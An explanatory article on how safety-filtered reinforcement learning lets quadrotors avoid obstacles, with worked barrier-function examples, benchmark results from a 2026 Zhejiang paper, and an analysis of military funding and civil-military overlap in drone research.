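# Civil-Military Overlap in Safety Research on Autonomous Drones

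## What drone safety research is and why armed forces want it

Drone safety research is the part of robotics and control engineering that aims to keep unmanned aircraft from hitting obstacles, falling, or leaving the limits their operators set. Much of it concerns quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers that can hover and turn on the spot. Engineers used to write every steering rule by hand. Many laboratories now train a neural network to steer instead, which leaves no written rules that engineers can read to check that the drone will avoid obstacles. Much of the research looks for ways around this problem.

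*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, reports drone flights through a real forest at up to 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h). A trained network steered the drone. Near obstacles, a safety filter corrected the network's commands, changing them as little as possible to keep the drone in a safe set of states. The paper lists logistics, search and rescue, and exploration as uses. It lists no military use, but a soldier who wants to send a drone through a forest faces the same engineering problem.

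### Three meanings of "safety"

People call a drone safe when it does not crash, and an AI system safe when it does what its designers or users intend. They may also call a weapon safe, or at least responsible, when the people who use it obey the law. A machine can have any one of these properties without the others.

Keeping a drone from crashing is part of engineering safety, which means preventing a machine from causing unintended harm or loss in operation. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) uses a self-driving car to distinguish safety requirements from ordinary ones. An ordinary requirement is that the car must get into the correct lane for a turn, while a safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force other road users to brake or swerve hard. For a drone, the ordinary requirement might be to cross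 a wood at 7 metres per second, and the safety requirement to stay half a metre from every branch. Khlaaf recommends building AI risk assessments on frameworks such as MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard, so armed forces are already familiar with safety in this sense.

Khlaaf argues that safety should cover more than most drone engineers include, extending to harm caused by a system's intended use even when it works exactly as specified. An accurate bomber would then count as a hazard. The Zhejiang experiments use a much narrower test that doesn't consider the drone's purpose. In the simulated benchmark, a run succeeds if the drone gets within five metres of the goal without a collision.

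The second property, doing what people intend, is usually called alignment. Khlaaf treats it as another kind of requirement, because it concerns what somebody wants. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) defines it for military systems as staying within lawful orders, mission objectives and ethical limits such as avoiding civilian harm. That definition covers both obedience and legality, but an attack can follow orders and still be unlawful. Suppose a drone flies through a wood without hitting anything and then strikes a clinic because a commander told it to. The drone was safe in the engineering sense and did what its user intended, but the attack was unlawful unless the clinic had lost its legal protection.

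*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, brought drone crashes into AI safety. It listed five research problems about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. One of the five was safe exploration. A machine that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, and in the physical world a bad try can wreck the machine. The paper's examples included a robot helicopter hard-coded to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, and a quadcopter that may experiment freely only while it is high enough for a person or another program to rescue it. The paper called safe exploration arguably the most studied of its problems, so it was adopting an existing literature more than starting one. It also mentioned the military implications of AI,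 along with privacy and fairness, but set these topics aside to focus on accidents.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) still includes safe exploration in its account of the field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers from a search that ended in November 2023. They found that safe reinforcement learning was one of four clusters and unsafe exploration was one of eight types of risk. They excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one narrow application, so they may have left out papers purely about drones.

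One paper about dodging trees can therefore count as robotics, engineering safety or AI safety, depending on who classifies it. Zhang and colleagues place theirs under aerial robotics, reinforcement learning, collision avoidance and safe control. Cano Córdoba (2025), at Graz University of Technology, works on shields, which check each action a controller proposes and block or replace the unsafe ones. In *Towards Responsible AI*, he uses "safety in AI" to cover everything from preventing system failures to meeting ethical and legal standards. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering the "Engineering Conception", and argues that it excludes projects a broader definition would admit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI definitions of safety seldom match those of safety-critical fields, including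 defence, and may contradict them. But it is criticising companies that offer large general-purpose models for military work. Flight controllers are a different case, because drone engineers mostly mean the same thing by "safety" as aircraft engineers do.

### How trial and error produces a pilot

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the training of a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The controller is a function: measurements go in and a command comes out. In the Zhejiang system the main input is a depth image of 100 by 60 pixels, each of which gives a distance. The drone's velocity, tilt, height and previous command go in as well, along with the position of the goal. The output is a thrust and three angles, a hundred times a second. At every step the simulator computes a reward r, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected value of

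r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number below 1 that makes early reward count for more than late reward.

Most of the skill is in choosing the reward. Zhang and colleagues add up seven terms, including progress toward the goal, distance from obstacles, smoothness, a penalty for collisions and a bonus for arrival. If progress is measured by straight-line distance, the drone gets stuck in U-shaped dead ends, because the way out leads away from the goal for a while. The Zhejiang group instead measured progress along the shortest clear path, which a simulator can compute because it has the whole map. In simulated scenes that were new to the network, at a target speed of 5 metres per second, that change alone raised the success rate from 35% to about 68%. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the system to stay within stated limits, such as a minimum distance from obstacles.

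Learning by trial and error takes a great many crashes, so engineers train the network in simulation. Zhang and colleagues trained with 1,000 simulated quadrotors at a time, in 16 computer-generated scenes of trees and cylinders. No simulator matches a real aircraft exactly, and a network fitted to the simulator's quirks may fail outdoors. Engineers call this mismatch the reality gap, and they usually address it by varying the simulator during training, so that the real drone resembles one more variation.

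*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for a racing drone at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. During training, the team varied most of the physical constants, such as those for drag and motor response, by 40% or 50%. The finished network is tiny, with three layers of 64 neurons, and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. In April 2025 the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi, using one onboard camera and a motion sensor, with no outside positioning system. DeGeurin calls this the first AI win over a human pilot in an international racing competition (*An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, 2026).

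This is strong evidence that training in simulation carries over to a real machine at speeds up to 100 km/h, but weaker evidence about flight through unknown clutter, because the Delft software had a map of the gates. In a four-drone race, the team came third because its drone had no way to avoid the others. Simulated crash rates also predicted real ones poorly, since the simulator did not properly model the vision system's errors. The Zhejiang drone flew without a map of its surroundings. At 7 metres per second, it completed the two most cluttered of four indoor courses nine times out of ten on one and eight out of ten on the other.

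### Flight without satellites or a radio link

Many civilian jobs take drones to places where satellite navigation works badly or not at all. *Overview of intelligent obstacle avoidance decision-making and safety control technologies* (Chen, Zhen and Jiang, 2026), a Chinese review of low-altitude drones, cites studies of nuclear power stations, transmission lines, offshore wind farms, parcel routes in cities and rescue at sea. It describes several substitutes for satellite positioning. A drone can build a map from laser or camera data while working out its position on it, a technique called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), or it can take its position from radio beacons. Somebody has to install the beacons beforehand, which is practical in a factory but not on a patrol.

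In war, enemies jam the satellite navigation and radio signals that drones use. A drone that depends on these signals is then lost, often in the last few hundred metres of its flight, where trees, walls and wires are thickest. Armed forces want drones that can continue without the signals to scout inside buildings or under a forest canopy, bring supplies to a cut-off unit, search an area as a group, or reach a target and hit it.

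Chinese suppliers advertise products to meet that demand. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) reports that the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation says one person can control a swarm of 96 of its drones. The company's engineers told state television that the drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal". A small firm, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, offers a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for a ten-inch strike quadrotor. These are sellers' claims, so they are better evidence of what buyers want than of what the drones can do. Target recognition is also a different function from obstacle avoidance, although a strike drone that has lost contact with its pilot needs both. Hosford adds a motive unrelated to jamming, which is that greater autonomy could let the Chinese armed forces field more drones without more operators or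 training.

The Pentagon also plans to buy small drones in large numbers, with about 60,000 coming from the winners of a single contest (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*).

### Universities, companies and armed forces

University laboratories publish most of the methods described so far, and their funding comes from various sources. Cano Córdoba acknowledges funding from the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme and the Austrian state of Styria. Drone companies can have close ties to these laboratories. The Zhejiang paper also lists an address at Differential Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, for all seven of its authors. Defence ministries pay for some research and buy the products. Arms makers do their own research and recruit on campus.

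Arms companies look for talent through contests, among other ways. In 2019 the US arms maker Lockheed Martin co-organised a drone racing series with a $1 million prize, and the Delft laboratory won the championship. George Mason University's *George Mason students fly into first place with no GPS, no grade* (2026) describes a student team that won a competition run by Raytheon, another US arms maker, with a drone that used cameras and onboard sensors instead of satellite positioning. Anduril, a newer US weapons company, runs the AI Grand Prix, in which teams submit software to fly identical drones. First prize is $500,000 and a job at the company, unless the winner is from China, Semafor reported. The organisers also promise to screen the best university entrants in person for internships and jobs. A Georgia Tech team placed seventh of about 3,000 in the virtual rounds (Troha, 2026, *Woodruff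 School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*).

Dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes. Some drone products barely fit this definition. Hosford found radar-absorbing coatings and 100-kilometre data links for sale alongside ordinary civilian goods, and doubts that civilians would buy many of either. Obstacle-avoidance software is harder to classify because a rescue service and an assault unit could want the same product, so nobody can tell from the software alone which purpose it is meant for.

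Under China's national policy of military-civil fusion, the Communist Party moves technology, people and facilities between the civilian and defence sectors, with the stated goal of building a world-class military. Xi Jinping heads the commission that coordinates the policy. Seven universities with long-standing ties to the defence industry are known as the Seven Sons of National Defence: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. They answer to the civilian Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, while the National University of Defense Technology belongs to the armed forces. Zhejiang University is neither one of the seven nor a military university. The obstacle-avoidance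 review lists an address at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics for Jiang, its contact author, but most of the applications it cites are civilian.

Universities in the United States and Europe also have ties to the defence sector, as the contests show, and research contracts create much closer ties than prizes do. China differs in having a party strategy that makes such ties a national aim. That strategy is a reason to look closely at Chinese laboratories, but it is little evidence of what any particular laboratory has done.

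### Four kinds of finding

Reports of "links" between drone laboratories and armed forces tend to run together four findings that need different evidence and support different conclusions.

A shared method is the easiest kind of overlap to show. The Zhejiang safety filter uses high-order control barrier functions, a mathematical method for keeping a moving system inside a safe region. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in the Chinese journal *Fire Control & Command Control* that applies the same method to drone guidance. Two groups found the same published mathematics useful, and neither had to know of the other to do so.

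A shared funder is a body that pays for both civilian laboratory work and military development. We can learn from this who wanted the research and perhaps why, but not whether the funder ever used the results.

A shared author means that someone at a civilian laboratory has published with someone at a defence-linked institution, or holds posts at both. The two sides were certainly in contact, but anything they exchanged beyond the published paper is unknown. The number of such cases depends heavily on which institutions one counts as defence-linked.

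Proving a transfer takes much more evidence. A document or physical example must show that a named result, such as code, a design or a patent, was used in a named military system. Drone racing in the US comes close to this standard but doesn't meet it. Neros Technologies builds the drones for Anduril's race, and *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) lists the company as one of the two top scorers in the Pentagon's contest. The same manufacturer therefore supplies both the drones that run students' software and drones ordered by the Pentagon, but this would count as a transfer only if code from the race were found on a drone that the Pentagon bought.

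## How a safety filter works and what it adds to a drone

Whether an armed force would want the Zhejiang safety filter depends on what the filter does for a drone. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, sorts safe reinforcement learning into three approaches: shaping the reward to favour safe behaviour, setting a separate limit on a safety cost, and blocking unsafe actions while the machine is running. Zhang and colleagues reward safe flying during training and correct unsafe commands in flight. They set no cost limit, but much of the theory starts from one, and that approach's main weakness is a good reason to add a filter.

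### A limit on average cost

If a crash is only a penalty in the reward, the engineer has to guess how large the penalty should be. With a small penalty, training can produce a drone that takes risky shortcuts. With a large one, it can produce a drone that barely moves. Constrained RL replaces the guess with a limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the task as finding the controller π that gives

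the largest J(π) such that J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected total reward, J_C(π) is the expected total of a separate safety cost, and d is the limit. Suppose a flight costs 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Then d = 0.01 allows one crash per hundred flights on average.

A common way to solve this is to put an adjustable price λ on the cost. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

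minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The engineer chooses the limit d, and the computer adjusts λ during training. It simulates a batch of flights, measures their cost and compares it with d. If the cost is too high, the computer raises λ, so the next adjustment of the network gives more weight to safety. If the cost is below the limit, it lowers λ, so the next adjustment gives more weight to reward.

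The trouble is that J_C is an average over whole flights. As Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, point out, a limit on total cost can permit brief violations, and for a drone a brief violation may be a collision. They replaced the total with a smooth approximation of the worst moment:

(1/κ) log[(e^(κc₁) + … + e^(κc_T))/T]

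Here c₁ to c_T are the costs at each of T steps, and a larger κ brings the result closer to the maximum. If a flight of 100 steps has a cost of 1 at one step and 0 at the rest, the average is 0.01, which looks harmless, but the formula gives about 0.54 with κ = 10. A controller trained this way flew a real quadrotor without further training. The team supplied the positions and sizes of the obstacles, so the controller didn't have to find them.

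Even with a better cost function, the guarantees proven for constrained RL are fairly weak. Achiam and colleagues prove only that each training step keeps the cost near the limit, and their bound on the overshoot has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this multiplies the rest of the expression by 10,000, so the bound can be far above the limit even when actual costs are not. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that methods with an adjustable penalty often work well but, unlike shields, cannot prove that a system is safe at any given time.

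### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), partly funded by US military research agencies, describes a separate checker that works alongside the learning controller. The paper's running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An engineer first writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen over time. For example, G(level < 100) means that the level is always below 100. The tank must also never run dry, and its inlet valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, to limit wear.

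The engineer then supplies a model of the environment. In this model, between 1 and 2 litres a second flow into the tank when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The model can be crude, but it must include everything the real tank might do.

A computer uses the rule and the model to build a game between the controller and the environment. It works out every state from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. An action is safe if it is certain to lead to another such state. Opening the valve at 94 litres is unsafe because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and fill the tank. The shield therefore blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

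The calculation is similar for a drone. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a grid of cells, some occupied by buildings, and a wind that can push the drone diagonally. The computer marks the building cells as unsafe. It then marks any cell from which the wind could force the drone into a marked cell, whichever way the drone steers, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield keeps the drone in the unmarked cells.

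A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the controller chooses it. Alshiekh and colleagues tested both kinds in small simulations. In one simulation, a car learned to drive around a block. It learned faster with a shield and never crashed, whereas the car without one was still hitting walls at the end of training.

These guarantees depend on how accurate the model is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues observe that engineers seldom know the environment's dynamics well enough, and propose a shield that works from data and allows for uncertainty in the data. Other shields tolerate a small risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) show one that blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of leading to an unsafe state within 15 steps. If every action is too risky, it allows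 the least risky ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a controller can take a permitted risk repeatedly and so exceed the intended total risk. Fourteen independent risks of 5% give about an even chance of at least one accident.

Pranger and Könighofer also say that few RL researchers use shields, because building the model takes expertise in formal methods and the software has been awkward to connect. Scale is another obstacle, because the best shielding methods handle billions of states, but a drone's position, speed and tilt vary continuously.

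For continuous control, engineers often use a method that *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) calls action projection. The software finds the safe command closest to the one the controller proposed, instead of picking a safe action from a list. The Zhejiang filter does this and defines "safe" with a barrier function.

### Barrier functions

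A barrier function assigns each state of a system a number that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary of the safe set and negative outside it. For a drone, this function, b, could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Roughly, the theorem is that a system stays inside the safe set exactly when b never decreases on the boundary.

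A controller that waited until it reached the boundary would have to stop dead. The modern condition therefore applies throughout the safe set. Its simplest form is

b′ + γb ≥ 0

where b′ is the rate of change of b and γ is a positive constant, unrelated to the discount factor. The condition limits the speed of approach to γ times the remaining distance. With γ = 1 per second, a drone 4 metres outside the margin may approach at up to 4 m/s, and a drone 1 metre outside it at up to 1 m/s. If the drone always flies at the limit, b shrinks as e^(−γt) and never reaches zero. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind.

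A quadrotor adds a complication, because its motors change its acceleration, and only through that its speed. Acceleration does not appear in b′, so the filter needs a condition on the second derivative. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, derives it by applying the simple condition twice. Define ψ = B′ + α₁B, where B is the barrier function, and require ψ′ + α₂ψ ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives

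B″ + (α₁ + α₂)B′ + α₁α₂B ≥ 0

If α₁ and α₂ are both 3, the coefficients are 6 and 9.

Consider a drone flying straight at a tree 4 metres away, with a safety radius of 0.5 metres. Let g be the gap and B = g² − 0.25, so B is now 15.75. The derivatives are B′ = 2gg′ and B″ = 2(g′)² + 2gg″. The sign convention is that g′ is negative while the gap is closing, and a positive g″ means braking. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, g′ = −5, and the condition becomes

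(50 + 8g″) + 6 × (−40) + 9 × 15.75 ≥ 0

which gives g″ ≥ 6.03. The drone must brake at about 6.0 m/s². At 3 m/s, it becomes

(18 + 8g″) + 6 × (−24) + 9 × 15.75 ≥ 0

which gives g″ ≥ −1.97. No braking is necessary, and the drone could even speed up a little.

Steady braking at about 3.6 m/s² would also stop the faster drone half a metre from the tree. The filter instead brakes harder at first and eases off as the drone slows, so in this example it is more cautious than physically necessary.

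In three dimensions the gap becomes an arrow, which makes sign errors easier to make. Zhang and colleagues draw the arrow from the drone to the obstacle, so the velocity and acceleration in their formulas must be rates of change of that arrow. For a stationary obstacle such as a tree, these are the drone's own velocity and acceleration with the signs reversed. Rahmadiansah draws the arrow from the obstacle to the drone, so the drone's own values go in unchanged.

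The last step is to choose a command. The network has proposed an acceleration, a_raw, and the filter solves a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

minimise ½|a − a_raw|², subject to the barrier condition

If a_raw already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. If it doesn't, and there is only one obstacle, the filter adds just enough acceleration directly away from that obstacle to meet the condition. In the example at 5 m/s, the filter changes a command to hold speed into a command to brake at 6.0 m/s², but leaves a command to brake at 7 m/s² unchanged. It doesn't affect sideways motion, so the network can still steer around the tree.

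### The Zhejiang drone

The system that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026 uses barrier functions twice, once in training and once in flight.

The steering network compresses each depth image into a short list of numbers. A memory unit combines these with the drone's motion and the direction of the goal over successive steps, which helps when a single image is noisy or incomplete. During training, a second network estimates how well each flight is going. It receives exact data from the simulator, while the steering network gets the noisy measurements it will rely on outdoors.

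The safety reward is b′ + γb, limited to between −2 and 0. With γ = 1, a drone 2 metres outside the safety margin and closing at 3 m/s would lose one point (before weighting), while one closing at 1.5 m/s would lose nothing. The reward therefore penalises a fast approach well before a collision. The lower limit keeps a few very large penalties from destabilising training. The simulator computes b from its full map of the scene.

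Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with a simpler way to encourage caution, a wider fixed margin of 0.4 metres around every obstacle. In 160 simulated runs at 5 m/s, the drone succeeded 92.5% of the time with the safety reward and about 87% with the wider margin. A wide margin closes off narrow gaps at any speed, while the barrier condition depends on how fast the drone is flying.

A reward only encourages safe flying, so the team added the filter for deployment. A hundred times a second, the software converts the latest depth data into a cloud of points and finds the obstacle point nearest the drone. It converts the network's thrust and angles into an acceleration, checks the second-order barrier condition, and corrects the acceleration if necessary. An ordinary flight controller then sets the motor speeds. The correction took 0.09 milliseconds on average and always less than 0.4,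 well within the 10 available at each step. Aerospace engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance, meaning that a simple, checkable component supervises a complicated one.

### What the filter changed

To find out what each component contributed, Zhang and colleagues tested versions of the system in eight simulated scenes it had never encountered, full of tilted cylinders, frames and thin poles. Each version made 50 runs per scene at each speed, or 400 runs per speed. All the versions below included the reward for progress along the shortest clear path.

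| Target speed | No safety component | Safety reward | Safety reward and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 62.25% | 84.50% | 88.75% |
| 5 m/s | 67.75% | 94.00% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 56.25% | 52.25% | 75.00% |
| 9 m/s | 43.75% | 37.25% | 47.50% |

Adding the filter to the safety reward raised success from 94% to 100% at 5 m/s, from 52.25% to 75% at 7 m/s, and from 37.25% to 47.5% at 9 m/s. At 7 m/s that is 300 successful runs instead of 209, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The drone's average speed at that setting fell only from 6.99 to 6.79 m/s, so the improvement didn't come from flying slowly. In what the paper calls complex simulation tests, the filter acted in 13.06% of control steps, and the network flew the drone on its own in the rest.

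At 7 and 9 m/s, the safety reward on its own made the drone less successful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that at such speeds the drone's inertia makes its safety margin too sensitive to small control errors for the network to learn from a reward. Much of the filter's gain at 9 m/s therefore made up for this loss. The full system succeeded in only 15 more runs out of 400 than the version with no safety component, a difference that could be chance. The team didn't report a version with the filter but without the safety reward, which might have done better at high speed.

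The filter can also keep a drone from making progress. Most versions did worse at 3 m/s than at 5 m/s, even though slower flight might seem safer. Zhang and colleagues think failures at 3 m/s came mostly from drones getting stuck. Commands are smaller at low speed, so a correction of a given size can cancel most of the forward motion. Jin and colleagues describe the same problem in shields that intervene only at the last moment. A robot may oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck and never finish its task.

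Zhang and colleagues also compared the full system with four other methods, in 16 scenes and 160 runs per speed. A conventional planner, which builds a map and plans a path through it, succeeded in 71% of runs at 3 m/s but in only one of the 160 at 5 m/s, because it couldn't update its map and plan fast enough. At a target speed of 9 m/s, the Zhejiang system succeeded in 56.88% of runs and the strongest learned competitor in 51.25%. However, the competitor's actual speed levelled off near 3 m/s, while the Zhejiang drone averaged 7.58 m/s in its successful runs.

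The team ran all its comparisons with and without the filter in simulation. Its real flights used the full system, so they are good evidence that the system works outdoors, but they don't show how much the filter contributed there.

### Where the guarantee stops

Zhang and colleagues say the filter enforces strict collision-avoidance constraints on a "provably safe set", but the proof covers much less than that phrase suggests. In the benchmark at 9 m/s, 69 of 160 runs failed, though some of these drones may have got stuck instead of crashing, since the success rate doesn't separate the two. Rahmadiansah lists three conditions for a filter of this type. The drone must start far enough away and slowly enough, the calculation must include every obstacle that matters, and at every moment some command within the drone's power must satisfy all the constraints.

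In the worked example, "slowly enough" means that B′ + 3B must be at least zero. At a gap of 4 metres, that allows a closing speed of up to 5.9 m/s. Suppose the tree first comes into view from behind another trunk at 4 metres, with the drone flying at 9 m/s. If the network keeps commanding constant speed and the drone brakes exactly as the formula requires, it still hits the tree at about 3.6 m/s, even with unlimited thrust. These coefficients come from the example, not the Zhejiang drone, but any filter of this type has such a limit.

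Sensing can also fail in more ordinary ways. If the camera overestimates the 4-metre gap by a metre, the braking the filter requires at 5 m/s drops from 6.0 to 2.7 m/s². Moving obstacles are even harder to handle. If the drone flies at 3 m/s towards another aircraft approaching at 2 m/s, the gap closes at 5 m/s, but a filter that treats the other aircraft as fixed uses 3 m/s and applies no braking.

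*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) notes that an earlier depth-based filter keeps no history and so cannot account for obstacle velocity. Zhang and colleagues don't describe a step for estimating velocity either. In 100 simulated runs among dense moving obstacles, their drone succeeded 64% of the time. Most failures happened when an obstacle came from outside the camera's view. The real drone avoided a moving obstacle in all ten test flights, but that obstacle moved at only 0.5 m/s.

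Some demonstrations avoid the sensing problem. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a real quadrotor weaves between nine cylinders, but external cameras track its position 240 times a second and the experimenters supply the position of each cylinder. This is a fair test of the mathematics, but it provides little evidence of how a drone would perform in a wood using only its own sensors.

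The filter also depends on a model of how the drone moves. The second-order condition assumes the drone can change its acceleration instantly, but a quadrotor has to tilt before it can brake, which takes time. Wind or a worn propeller adds further error. Ames and colleagues show that the barrier condition partly makes up for these errors, because it drives the system back towards the safe set if something pushes it out.

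A safety margin also helps. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a test in which noise and modelling errors briefly pushed a delivery robot's barrier value below zero, but the robot hit nobody because its designers had built in a margin.

Thrust sets the hardest limit. In the worked example, the filter requires about 12 m/s² of braking at 7 m/s and 16 m/s² at 9 m/s. To brake that hard while holding its height, a quadrotor would have to lean back 51 and 59 degrees respectively, with thrust of 1.6 and 1.9 times its weight. Many drones limit their tilt to below what they can physically manage, to avoid losing control.

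Rahmadiansah simulated a drone flying a three-obstacle course under various acceleration limits. With a limit of 0.75 m/s², the drone avoided all three obstacles. At 0.5 m/s², the quadratic program had no solution at 352 time steps, and the drone flew deep into an obstacle. Several obstacles at once can cause the same failure, because the drone may be able to avoid each one but not all of them together. Zhang and colleagues' quadratic program has no limit on thrust or tilt, so it can return an acceleration that the drone cannot produce. This may explain some of the failures at 9 m/s, though the paper includes no test of that explanation.

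### Safety that buys speed

Within these limits, the safety filter in the Zhejiang experiment also let the drone fly faster at the same success rate. Suppose an operator will accept the loss of one drone in four. Without the filter, the version trained with the safety reward falls to 75% success at about 6 m/s, assuming success falls steadily between the tested speeds. With the filter, it reaches 7 m/s at the same success rate. The operator could instead keep the filter, stay at 5 m/s and lose almost no drones. Safety engineering often makes higher speeds practical, as when better brakes let a train run faster on the same track.

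For armed forces, the gain means that more of their drones will arrive and will spend less time exposed on the way. The method therefore helps meet two military needs, navigating to a given point and surviving in cluttered surroundings. It meets them only partly because the drone still needs estimates of its own speed and the goal's location, which the filter does not supply.

The method doesn't identify or choose targets, and it doesn't release weapons. The network's inputs and outputs don't represent what an object is or whom it belongs to, and the goal comes from outside the network.

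Surviving in clutter also does not mean the drone would survive an attack. Unlike a tree, an interceptor can move and approach from behind, where this drone has no camera.

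## Who pays for the research

US military agencies helped pay for the original shielding paper, according to the list of funders in the 2017 preprint by Alshiekh and colleagues. Mohammed Alshiekh and Ufuk Topcu, then at the University of Texas at Austin, had two awards from the Air Force Research Laboratory, one from the Army Research Office and one from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-shot military technology. Topcu and Scott Niekum also had a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds much of the computer science research in US universities. The Austrian Science Fund supported Roderick Bloem and Bettina Könighofer, and a German government scheme supported Rüdiger Ehlers through the University of Bremen.

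The Army and DARPA award numbers have a 1 after the year, which is the Pentagon's code for a grant. Both Air Force numbers have a C, for contract, and a contract normally commits the recipient to deliver something specific.

Three military agencies funded these researchers' work, but the funding doesn't show that any of them has put a shield in a drone, or even asked for shields. One award can support a laboratory for years and appear in the acknowledgements of many papers. One of the preprint's tests used the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, and none involved a drone.

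### The Pentagon's research budget

The Pentagon sorts its research and development spending into eight categories, numbered 6.1 to 6.8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Basic research (6.1) seeks knowledge with no specific application in mind. The National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022) defines applied research (6.2) as looking for the means to meet a specific, recognised need. A general theorem about barrier functions would fit under 6.1, and a project to get quadrotors through a forest without satellite navigation would fit under 6.2. Advanced technology development (6.3) comes next, and most of the higher categories cover prototypes, complete systems and upgrades to equipment already in service.

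In practice, basic and applied research are hard to distinguish. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005) concluded that having no specific application in mind was not a useful test for telling them apart.

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a line-by-line budget list from April 2026, gives these totals in billions of dollars:

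| Fiscal year | 2025 (actual) | 2026 (planned) | 2027 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | 2.68 | 2.40 | 2.14 |
| Applied research (6.2) | 6.23 | 7.94 | 6.09 |
| All research, development and testing | 143.3 | 210.4 | 343.7 |

If Congress agreed to the request, basic research would fall from 1.9% of the total in 2025 to 0.6% in 2027. In its part of the list, the Army asked to cut its university research initiatives from $105 million to $63 million. It requested nothing for a separate line on basic research in AI and machine learning, which had $17 million in 2026, though it may pay for similar work under other headings. Some of the money would go instead to applied research on drones launched from other vehicles, which would rise from $18 million to $23 million, and to advanced development of defenses against small enemy drones, which would rise from $8 million to $157 million.

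Universities carried out 48.8% of the Pentagon's basic research in 2016, according to *Defense Science and Technology Funding*. The Science Coalition (2025), which lobbies for research universities, still puts the share at nearly half. At that rate, universities would have received about $1.3 billion in 2025 across all fields, from materials to medicine.

Some universities depend on this money far more than others. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) cites a 2023 university presentation that put the Pentagon's share of Carnegie Mellon University's research funding at 42%. Only two universities received more Pentagon money. The figure covers all of Carnegie Mellon's research, so it doesn't show how much went to drones.

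### From call to grant

Pentagon agencies announce what research they want in public notices, many of which are called Broad Agency Announcements. A researcher usually replies first with a white paper, a summary of a few pages. If a programme officer likes the idea, the researcher writes a full proposal, and reviewers judge its scientific quality and its relevance to defence. Any award goes to the university, which pays the students and buys the drones.

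Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, who are critics of military funding, collected 7,187 documents from Pentagon funding calls issued between 2007 and 2023, searched them with software and read a selection closely. They found that even calls for basic research steer applicants towards military needs. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, is for "blue sky" research, but the work must relate to long-term national security, and the programme also aims to train students for the defence workforce. A Navy call covers both basic and applied research on AI. Another, on networked battlefield devices, funds a core of basic research and offers a path to applied funding.

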